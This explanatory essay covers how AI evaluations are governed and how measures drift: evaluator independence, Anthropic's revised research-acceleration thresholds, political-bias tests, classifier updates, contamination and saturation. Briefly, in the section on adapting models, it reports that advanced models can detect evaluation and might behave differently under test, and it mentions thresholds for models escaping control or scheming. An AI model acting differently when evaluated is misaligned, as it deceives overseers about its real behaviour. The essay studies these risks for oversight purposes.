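Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't make its regulator leave.

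Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate are a separate problem. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators cannot hold equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo Research removes staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably risk displeasing a company.

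Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A firm with at least $1 billion at stake has a reason to choose measures its client will accept, even if nobody asks it to.

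Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. The disagreement is good evidence that social ties don't stop METR from publishing unwelcome findings. But it doesn't address the point about authority, because METR can't make Anthropic act on a finding or guarantee its own access next year.

The makers of public benchmarks can have the same conflict of interest. In December 2024 OpenAI used o3's results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to help advertise the model. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how the two organisations agreed to keep OpenAI's funding secret until o3's release. The organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its model on the problems. Epoch's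 Tamay Besiroglu said in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, but not to a set of problems that Epoch was holding back for independent tests.

The secrecy did harm, because someone who read about o3's score in December could not take into account that OpenAI had also paid for the test. But Branford and Kraft go too far when they think that such behaviour invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. An independent test on the held-back problems could still show whether the score was sound, and they offer no proof that OpenAI trained on the rest.

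### Standards bodies and governments

Shared standards could reduce each company's freedom to set terms, but most evaluation standards are still voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes guidance on defining objectives and selecting evaluations. Transluce will use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe its working conditions in its final report on the OpenAI pilot. The Canadian government department ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that developers, outside evaluators, public agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because they have different interests. A common format would make their reports easier to compare, but developers could still disagree about which dangers to test.

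Governments can impose a choice of what to measure, and two orders that President Trump signed in 2025 did so in opposite ways. The first, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, signed in April, told federal agencies to stop relying on a measure. It set a US policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Under that doctrine, which the four-fifths rule helps to apply, an employer can be liable without intending to discriminate.

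The order rests on a view about what fairness means, and data on hiring can't settle whether that view is right. The order's supporters think the law should treat people as individuals, and that pressure to equalise outcomes leads employers towards racial balancing. Critics reply that employers seldom say they intend to discriminate, so unequal selection rates are often the only visible sign of a barrier.

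Workers can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. New York City also still requires employers to publish the ratio of selection rates for hiring software. A company there may therefore have to calculate a number for the city that federal enforcers have orders to treat as a lower priority.

In July a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order describes neutral models as nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of its examples of a model that isn't neutral is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

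The order's definition of neutrality uses the ideas of one political side as its example of dogma. Many people on that side regard those ideas as ordinary fairness, even though few people would defend a false picture of the American founders. The order also leaves the measurement to others, since it doesn't specify a test or a score. A vendor can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model or its own evaluations. The order applies only to what the government buys, but a developer that wants federal customers may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone.

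Governments also make these choices when they decide what to test themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a list of its priority areas, which includes misuse. If a government institute doesn't test for a risk, that risk may be examined by no one, or only by people the companies can dismiss.

### Two tests of political neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias within four months of the July order. Both companies had worked on the problem before the order, so it may not have caused either test. The two tests measure political bias in different ways.

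OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from several political angles, some neutral and some emotionally charged. A language model scored each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- inflaming the user's existing slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
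- refusing to engage without a good reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as asking for an argument for a Republican policy and one for the Democratic alternative. A language model judged whether the two answers showed equal depth, engagement and quality. Separate measures recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

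OpenAI, then, treats an answer as neutral if it lacks certain faults, while Anthropic's main score counts a model as neutral if it treats both sides alike. Suppose a chatbot cheers on an angry liberal and an equally angry conservative. The answers match, so it could do well on Anthropic's even-handedness score, but OpenAI's test would mark both answers down for inflaming the user. Now suppose it writes a detailed essay for one side and a polite but thinner one for the other. Anthropic's test is designed to catch this difference, but a grader who sees one answer at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

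Both tests require somebody to decide which questions have two legitimate sides. A model that argues equally well for and against a tax cut seems fair, but few people want it to argue equally well for and against the existence of smallpox. Many questions fall between these two, and people disagree about whether the evidence on them is settled. Both companies also focused on US politics, and the political centre varies by country.

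The headline figures can't be compared. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of answers were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. Anthropic rated its own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 95% and 94% of pairs, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for xAI's Grok 4.

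Anthropic chose the definition, wrote the test and used one of its own models as the main judge. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but two rivals scored better than Anthropic, and it released the test so that others could run or change it. Anthropic also conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias. An agency that buys a model because of either score adopts that company's definition, whatever the order was meant to require.

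### Do numbers entrench power or restrain it?

Branford and Kraft see cases like FrontierMath as part of a pattern in which high scores bring labs prestige, citations and public trust. As competitive models become more expensive to build, these rewards go increasingly to labs with industry money. Other researchers then design systems to do well on the same tests, so the tests influence what the whole field works on. Some tests, such as the widely used toxicity benchmark that relies on Perspective's scores, become unofficial standards despite known flaws.

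Those left out include smaller labs and the users whom a benchmark represents badly. In an earlier study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, Kraft and two colleagues found that several over-represented men and Western places, and that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Branford and Kraft connect this to the work of the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defined oppression as the ways social institutions limit people's ability to develop and express themselves. They argue that benchmarking involves four of her five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a researcher may reasonably report the usual scores because reviewers expect them, but doing so makes those scores harder for others to avoid.

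Branford and Kraft give stronger evidence that the contents of benchmarks are skewed than that benchmarks concentrate power. Rich labs would probably attract attention and talent without leaderboards, and a public test lets an unknown lab show that its model is as good as a famous one. But wealth helps with the test, because a lab that can afford several models can use different ones for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4 did this to improve the results.

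In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gives reasons to expect the opposite effect. He argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when they are too weak to rely on their own authority. French state engineers in the nineteenth century had high status and could use their judgment. Powerful opponents challenged the US Army Corps of Engineers' choice of dams and canals, so the Corps developed increasingly formal rules for comparing costs and benefits. Published rules let opponents check the Corps' decisions and made it harder for an engineer to favour a friend's project.

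*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) applies similar reasoning to software. A manager who rejects an applicant may not know the real reason and can easily invent a respectable one. Someone who builds a hiring algorithm has to specify the outcome it predicts, the information it uses and the data it learns from. Investigators can examine each of these choices and rerun the algorithm with one detail changed. The paper stresses that this works only if the law makes companies keep records and open them to inspection.

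The healthcare algorithm that predicted costs supports the argument for explicit targets, because Obermeyer and colleagues could test other targets on the same data. If doctors had picked patients by instinct, the same bias might have been much harder to find or correct. The car-loan project shows the argument's limits, because nobody outside the company would have known there was a choice of target to question.

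Porter also wrote that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Branford and Kraft would agree, though people can use a number this way and still be restrained by it. Anthropic's factor of two gave METR something definite to challenge, which a promise to act when research became "much faster" would not have done. But Anthropic had chosen the factor and controlled most of the evidence about whether it had been reached.

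In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

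## How a monitored quantity changes over time and how to notice

In August 2026, Anthropic said it had "not yet" met its threshold for automated research. On 10 November, five days after METR disputed Anthropic's reading of its own number, the company told investors that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the stock-market filing, where Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's research may well have sped up in between. But the August statement described acceleration already visible in the data, while the November one relied on forecasts, so the change from one to the other doesn't measure how much the research sped up.

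Drift is a change over time in what a monitored quantity measures or in what its reported value means. It has five common causes, and each leaves a different sign.

| What changes | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| The instrument, such as a classifier that its owner retrains | The same inputs get different scores |
| The definition | The same evidence leads to a different verdict |
| The use of the number | People base decisions on it that nobody tested it for |
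| The monitored system, which adapts to the measure | Scores rise on the familiar test but not on fresh questions or in real use |
| The surrounding world | The same score goes with different outcomes than before |

Nobody can tell these apart from a chart of the number alone, and several often happen together.

### A classifier that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, several times, with good reason, since slurs and coded insults change. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw kept no public log of the changes and gave users no way to stay on an old version. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it would not announce all of them there.

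In a 2023 study summarised by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text prompts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. The wording of the prompts had not changed, but about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to roughly 10,000.

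The rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark. This matters more than the fall itself because it means the update affected some models' text more than others', so no single correction factor can repair the old results. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older model's published one could have claimed an improvement that came only from Jigsaw's update.

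Rescoring old text separates the two. Suppose that a newspaper's share of toxic comments fell from 10% last year to 6% this year, and that the current version of the classifier rates 7% of last year's comments as toxic. Then the change is

$$6 - 10 = \underbrace{(7 - 10)}_{\text{classifier}} + \underbrace{(6 - 7)}_{\text{comments}}$$

Three of the four points come from the classifier and only one from the people writing comments. To work this out, the newspaper needs last year's comments and their old scores, but not the old classifier. It could also keep a fixed sample of comments and rescore it every month. Any sudden change in those scores would reveal an update, even if the vendor hadn't mentioned it.

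Jigsaw plans to shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to run this check. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to look up those scores, compare them with older published ones, and see where a replacement disagrees, but they won't be able to score new text. For example, they won't be able to test whether Perspective treated two religions differently by swapping one religion's name for the other in a comment and comparing the scores. And if a study found that toxicity fell on a website in 2022 but the study's texts are not in the archive, readers will never know how much of the fall came from an update to Perspective.

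### Old numbers, new uses

A number can also drift while its instrument and definition stay the same, because people start using it for something else. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used the Perspective classifier. Researchers evaluated the classifier itself in 83 papers, and used it to study online discussion in 50, to filter training text for language models in 29, and to test language models in 61.

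A limit that hardly matters for one use of a tool can make it unreliable for another. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit missing from its published documentation. It therefore scored all of a 300-character comment but only the first quarter of a 2,000-character chatbot answer, so abuse in the answer's last paragraph had no effect on the score. A researcher could have found this in a minute by adding an insult to the end of a long, polite text and checking whether the score changed.

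Anthropic's research threshold has also gained new uses. Under the current policy, a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable". The company must then get an outside review of its risk report if it has heavily redacted the report, and must sometimes delay development. The threshold now appears in documents for prospective investors too. A company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors early, but the prospect of a required review or delay gives it a reason to wait.

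This helps to explain why the filing seems to conflict with Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner points out that the report, dated one day before the filing, says the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both documents can be right, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about the company's expected rate of progress. But the duty to get an outside review depends on a model crossing the threshold, so on a literal reading, Anthropic could tell investors that it had met the threshold without triggering that duty. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's work by then, so the gap made little practical difference this time.

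### Seven revisions of one policy

A rewritten definition is easy to spot if the old text still exists. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and lists the changes at the back of the document, usually with reasons. Seven of those revisions came after the first major rewrite in October 2024, which changed what several thresholds did.

Under Anthropic's original policy, a model automatically triggered stricter safeguards if it could replicate autonomously, which roughly means copying itself and continuing to run without human help. The October 2024 version made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had considered, did not justify the stricter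 safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the two versions, objected that apart from a brief note on replication, the new policy did not address models escaping the company's control or scheming against it. Anthropic may have been right that the trigger was too sensitive, but removing it left a gap. The current policy partly fills that gap with a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work.

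The same October 2024 revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has been redefining that threshold since. The table lists the changes alongside the company's statements about its own models. The February statement is from Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), and the August one is from SiliconANGLE's account of the risk report.

| Date | Threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic on its own models |
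|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added, for models that can significantly advance AI development | |
| March 2025 | Split into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress | |
| 10 February 2026 | | Below the threshold, but ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| 24 February 2026 | Rewritten: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | |
| 2 April 2026 | Clarified: the doubling means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | |
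| 8 July 2026 | Revised: AI's help doesn't count if overall progress stays steady | |
| August 2026 | | Not met, but "less confident in this assessment" than before |
| 10 November 2026 | | Met, based on expectations |

A company's description of a change is not a reliable guide to how much changed. In April, Anthropic said on its policy page that neither of two updates significantly changed the substance. It said the same in the policy's changelog, but added that the new wording for this threshold "involves some substantive changes". Readers have to compare the old and new texts to judge for themselves, which Anthropic makes easier by publishing marked-up versions of its recent revisions.

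The July change needs some arithmetic. Let $k$ be how many times faster AI research goes with AI tools than it would go without them. Let $d$ be what the pace would have been without the tools, as a multiple of the old pace. Then the actual pace, compared with the old one, is

$$\text{overall pace} = k \times d$$

Suppose AI tools make research 2.4 times as fast, but good ideas have become so hard to find that progress without the tools would have fallen to half its old pace. The overall pace is then 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 times the old one. Someone who looks only at $k$ would conclude that AI had more than doubled the speed of research. Anthropic decided to base the threshold on the overall pace, so 1.2 falls well short of it.

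Anthropic's reason, that a steady pace may well continue, is sensible as long as whatever slows research keeps offsetting the help from AI. But suppose $d$ is 0.5 because of a chip shortage, and the shortage ends. The overall pace then jumps from 1.2 to 2.4 with no change in the AI tools, and the company crosses its threshold almost immediately. An overseer who wants time to prepare would also want to see $k$, even if it triggers nothing.

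Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The previous version, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The current version covers models that a well-funded team could use to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that sped up every step of a state programme without replacing its best scientists might have met the 2025 threshold but would not meet the current one. The current threshold does cover a model that could do the work of the one specialist a private group lacked, though a state with its own specialists might gain little from that model.

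In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds replacing scarce experts a reasonable scenario to put first, but worries that the new wording excludes other routes to a weapon. More broadly, Mowshowitz complains that companies take thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, Mowshowitz expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it. This may produce good decisions, but it gives up the main advantage of a threshold, which is that people agree in advance what they will do.

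*responsible scaling policy v3*, which gives the personal views of an Anthropic employee, responded to complaints of this kind when the February 2026 rewrite came out. It pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That answers anyone who thought the promises were unbreakable, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a particular revision was a good one.

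### Telling a correction from a convenient change

People improve definitions for good reasons, and they also loosen rules that are about to cost them something. The wording of a change rarely settles which has happened. Rescoring in both directions usually gives better evidence:

1. Apply the new rule to systems that the old rule has already judged.
2. Apply the old rule to the newest systems, including any that are waiting for a decision.
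3. List every verdict that flips, and find out whether anybody had called it wrong before the change.
4. Check how close a system was to the line when the change came, and whether someone with nothing to gain had to approve it.

A revision that corrects a measure tends to reverse old verdicts that people had already complained about, and whoever made the change will dislike some of the reversals. If the revision is merely convenient, it mostly changes the outcome of the case awaiting a decision.

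Anthropic's February 2026 wording compared progress with the years 2018–2024. By July, the baseline was the higher of two rates of progress without much help from AI: the expected rate and the fastest rate over an extended period. Suppose that progress on some index averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, that Anthropic would expect 10 now, and that the fastest extended period averaged 13. A threshold of twice the baseline would then be 20 points a year under the February wording and 26 under the July wording.

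| Progress in the year | February wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points (an earlier year) | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 23 points (the current year) | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 30 points (a possible future year) | Crossed | Crossed |

Only the current verdict changes, in the company's favour. That doesn't prove bad faith, because a fast stretch without AI help shows that 20 points could happen without runaway acceleration being far off. But it would be fair to ask whether the company chose 13 before or after it saw the 23.

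Outsiders can't do this with the real figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. They can check the timing, which looks bad. The February rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out the threshold. The July revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks the company's models might already have crossed the threshold. The board decides whether to approve changes, and the financially disinterested Long-Term Benefit Trust can only advise.

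Four months after the July revision, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met, so the new wording had not let it avoid that conclusion for long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the company had already crossed it. But according to Zinner, METR says that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by mid-July. On this evidence, the July revision looks more like an honest attempt to fix an awkward definition than an attempt to escape it. The February rewrite deserves more suspicion because it reduced what Anthropic had to do after crossing the threshold.

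A longer record of revisions also helps, because a company that only ever loosens things is harder to believe than one that sometimes makes corrections that reflect badly on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a correction of that kind. After finding that it had left the filters off on the platforms where contractors rate its models, Anthropic changed the verdict in its February 2026 risk report from "very low" risk to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, but said that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

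Other entries are harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late under its three-month rule, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. Under the new rule, those tests would have been almost three months early. The company said the short interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. This is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But to remove all doubt about its reasons, it could have met the old deadline once more before changing it.

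Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since nobody would dare to write a strict rule that could never change. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to an imminent event, and thinks companies should accept some real setbacks even when a rule looks silly. That seems right for thresholds that a company will reach only a few times, because one unnecessary delay matters little compared with knowing that the next threshold will hold.

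### Models that adapt and tests that run out

Goodhart's law covers cases where people or systems change in response to the measure. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues compare AI testing with the 2015 Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, but Gasser and colleagues think the greater danger is that training produces this behaviour without anyone intending it. They cite direct evidence that the most advanced models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

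Contamination is a simpler problem. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed this for several standard benchmarks in its report on GPT-4.

Testing models on new questions can show how much of a gain on a benchmark comes from better ability rather than familiarity with the test. Suppose a benchmark has been public for two years, and an old model trained before its release scores 60% while a new model scores 90%. The testers then write new questions of the same kind. The old model scores 60% again, which suggests that the new questions are about as hard as the old ones, but the new model scores only 72%. Only 12 of its 30 points of improvement remain on the new questions, and the other 18 probably came from familiarity with the test. Testers need to keep the old model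 available because without it they couldn't tell whether the new model's score fell because the new questions were harder.

A test can also stop working because models really have improved. This is called saturation, and it needs a different remedy. Under the common assumption that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, the same improvement in ability that lifts one model from 50% to 73% would lift a better one only from 95% to 98%. The first gain would be obvious, but the second would be hard to distinguish from chance variation on a 100-question test, where a single score of 95% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

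In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with that survey. The main question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so the results would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

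Anthropic also said in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and asked in one table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five participants at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR did not think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only on the worrying answers can shift the result only toward lower risk.

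METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. But the company had replaced a saturated measure with a weaker one just as its models were approaching the threshold. Nine months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warned that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

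A broad index can miss progress as well. Mowshowitz discusses "Model 2", which Anthropic built only for internal use. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, about a month of normal progress. But on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give it a wide range of skills. If so, the more a company specialises its internal models in research, the more a general index will understate the research ability that worries people. METR's main public estimate of Anthropic's speed-up uses Anthropic's general index.

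### When the world moves and the measure doesn't

Keeping a measuring instrument fixed prevents drift caused by changes to the instrument, but it can cause drift when the thing being measured changes. Suppose that a website gets 1,000 abusive posts a month and an unchanging classifier catches 80% of them. Slang changes, and two years later it catches 50%. The dashboard shows a fall from 800 abusive posts to 500, which looks like a 38% drop in abuse, although the site still gets 1,000 abusive posts a month. To notice this, somebody has to read a random sample of the posts that the classifier did not flag. If they find more abuse there than in earlier samples, the classifier is missing more than it used to.

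Jigsaw would have been wrong never to retrain Perspective, but users needed a dated list of versions and a way to run an old version alongside the new one so that they could tell the two kinds of change apart.

Measures of AI progress have a similar problem, because outsiders can no longer test the best models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from a single jump, progress had not sped up. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A public leaderboard can become a worse guide to what AI can do, even if its questions and scoring stay the same, just because companies keep more of their best models private.

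To tell whether good test scores still go with good behaviour, evaluators have to compare the scores with what happens after an AI system is released, but there isn't much data on that. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

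Outcomes also arrive late. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October 2026, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened to it before. Zinner observes that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is over. Anthropic's threshold allows for this by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Acting on forecasts gives people more time, but it makes the conclusion harder to check. METR says that Anthropic's redactions covered its forecasts for future models, so readers can't see the reasons for its conclusion.

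### Warning signs and expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues want regulators, auditors or standards bodies to review regularly whether measures still track what they are supposed to. They list four signs that a measure is tracking its target less well. None is conclusive, because most also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores suddenly reach the top of the scale | Models really did improve | Try harder questions of the same kind |
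| The best systems' scores bunch together | The systems really are equally good | Compare them on a different test |
| Scores rise but real-world results don't | The results take time to appear, or depend on other things | Follow the same users for longer |
| Test material turns up in training data | The model would have answered correctly anyway | Try fresh questions |

The third signal is the most useful because it compares the proxy with something closer to the construct, but it also has the least data available.

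Gasser and colleagues also propose that every major evaluation framework should carry a sunset clause, so that a benchmark stops being valid on a set date unless somebody has shown that it still works. They argue that all measures decay once enough people optimise for them. Their examples come from fierce commercial competition, and a measure may last much longer if nobody is rewarded for scoring well on it. But Perspective's scores drifted without anyone optimising for them, so an expiry date can be useful even where their argument doesn't apply. With one in place, researchers using Perspective would have had to check every year or two whether it had changed.

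The cost is comparability. If the test changes every year, nobody can draw a line from 2024 to 2027, and a company with disappointing results can blame the new test. Overlap reduces this cost. Suppose that testers run three models on both the old test and its replacement before retiring the old one:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 88% | 52% |
| C | 94% | 66% |

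A later model that scores 52% on the new test is roughly level with a model that scored 88% on the old one. The link works only within the range that both tests cover. A model that scores 85% on the new test has no equivalent on the old one, where scores were already close to the maximum. Three models are also too few for a reliable conversion if the tests measure slightly different abilities. Even so, a rough link is better than a break in the record, and it takes little work to make while the old models and questions still exist.

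A company might take advantage of an expiry date by letting an awkward test lapse and taking its time over a replacement. One way to prevent this is to keep the stricter safeguards in place until the new test is ready. Another is to agree beforehand on how the test will be revised, when nobody yet knows whom a revision will favour. Gasser and colleagues point to US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which a company submits a plan in advance describing how it may modify a device and how it will check each modification.

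A calendar date may also be the wrong trigger for retiring a measure. If AI progress doubles in speed, systems will change as much during a test's 12-month life as they once would have in 24 months. Anthropic's October 2024 rule for repeating its tests called for a new round after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, or after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. A similar expiry rule would retire a measure after a set amount of change in the systems it measures or after a fixed period, whichever came first.

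## How to bring the value judgment into the open

When a measure has an expiry date, somebody has to review whether it still works. They can do that only if they know what its designers wanted to measure, what alternatives they considered and why they chose this one. Designers rarely write this down, so a team that wants others to be able to check its choice should start by recording these reasons, before it has any results to defend.

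### Write down the choice and what it beat

The record can be short. It needs to state the construct and its definition, the alternatives the team rejected and why, who suffers from each kind of error, and who decided. For the US healthcare algorithm, one line might have read "we predict cost and not illness, because we have cost data for everyone". A nurse could have objected to that without seeing any data. The record could also include a line about consequences, because, as Jacobs argues, labeling a system "fair" under a narrow definition can make things worse by leading people to treat the unequal results the definition ignores as fair too.

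Figures from live use need more explanation. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, roughly the times when automated driving stopped and a person took over. A company with 20 disengagements has a lower rate than one with 10 if it drove ten times as far. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract" for such data. Before comparing systems, an evaluator states the ability in question, the outcome measured, how many chances there were for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and the point of comparison. The proposal has not yet been tested to see whether it changes anyone's conclusions.

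*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require AI developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the serious threats, that the test task is a good stand-in for the dangerous one, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. An honest record will therefore have some gaps, and writing "we don't know" next to an assumption helps readers judge how far to trust the result.

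Anthropic's published advice covers part of this. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company concedes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is more specific. It asks researchers who want grants from Anthropic to define a pass and a fail, admit gaps in the evidence, score each quality separately, check automated graders against human experts, and count both harmful answers and needless refusals. The last request may be the most useful, because a test that counts only one kind of error gives no weight to the other. Anthropic also wants clinicians and other specialists to help with borderline cases, but it doesn't ask researchers to consult users or to record who decided what counts as a pass.

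Few public results come with even basic documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects what developers and others have published about a test and marks what is missing. The tool also summarises for non-specialists what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information. Of the individual results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% limit.

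The tool found matching background records for only 211 of the benchmarks, so the 10.7% partly reflects what it could find. A complete card can also describe a bad choice. Reuel and colleagues warn that their completeness score measures whether the information exists, not whether the work was rigorous. Much of the decision-making is recorded not in the cards but in linked documents such as preregistrations, which are plans that researchers file before a study. None of the benchmarks had a preregistration on record, so a reader couldn't find out which definitions the designers had rejected.

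### Rerun the verdict under the other choices

After listing the alternatives it rejected, a team can recompute its verdict under each one to see whether the choice mattered, which the list alone doesn't show. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, and they invented it because researchers who made slightly different but reasonable choices kept getting different results from the same data.

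Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted multiverse analysis to fairness. Their example is a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as whether to include race as an input, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off. Each decision had between two and five options, which gave 61,440 combinations. The analyst trains the model under each combination and calculates its accuracy and a fairness metric. The analyst then compares the results to find which decisions change the fairness metric most.

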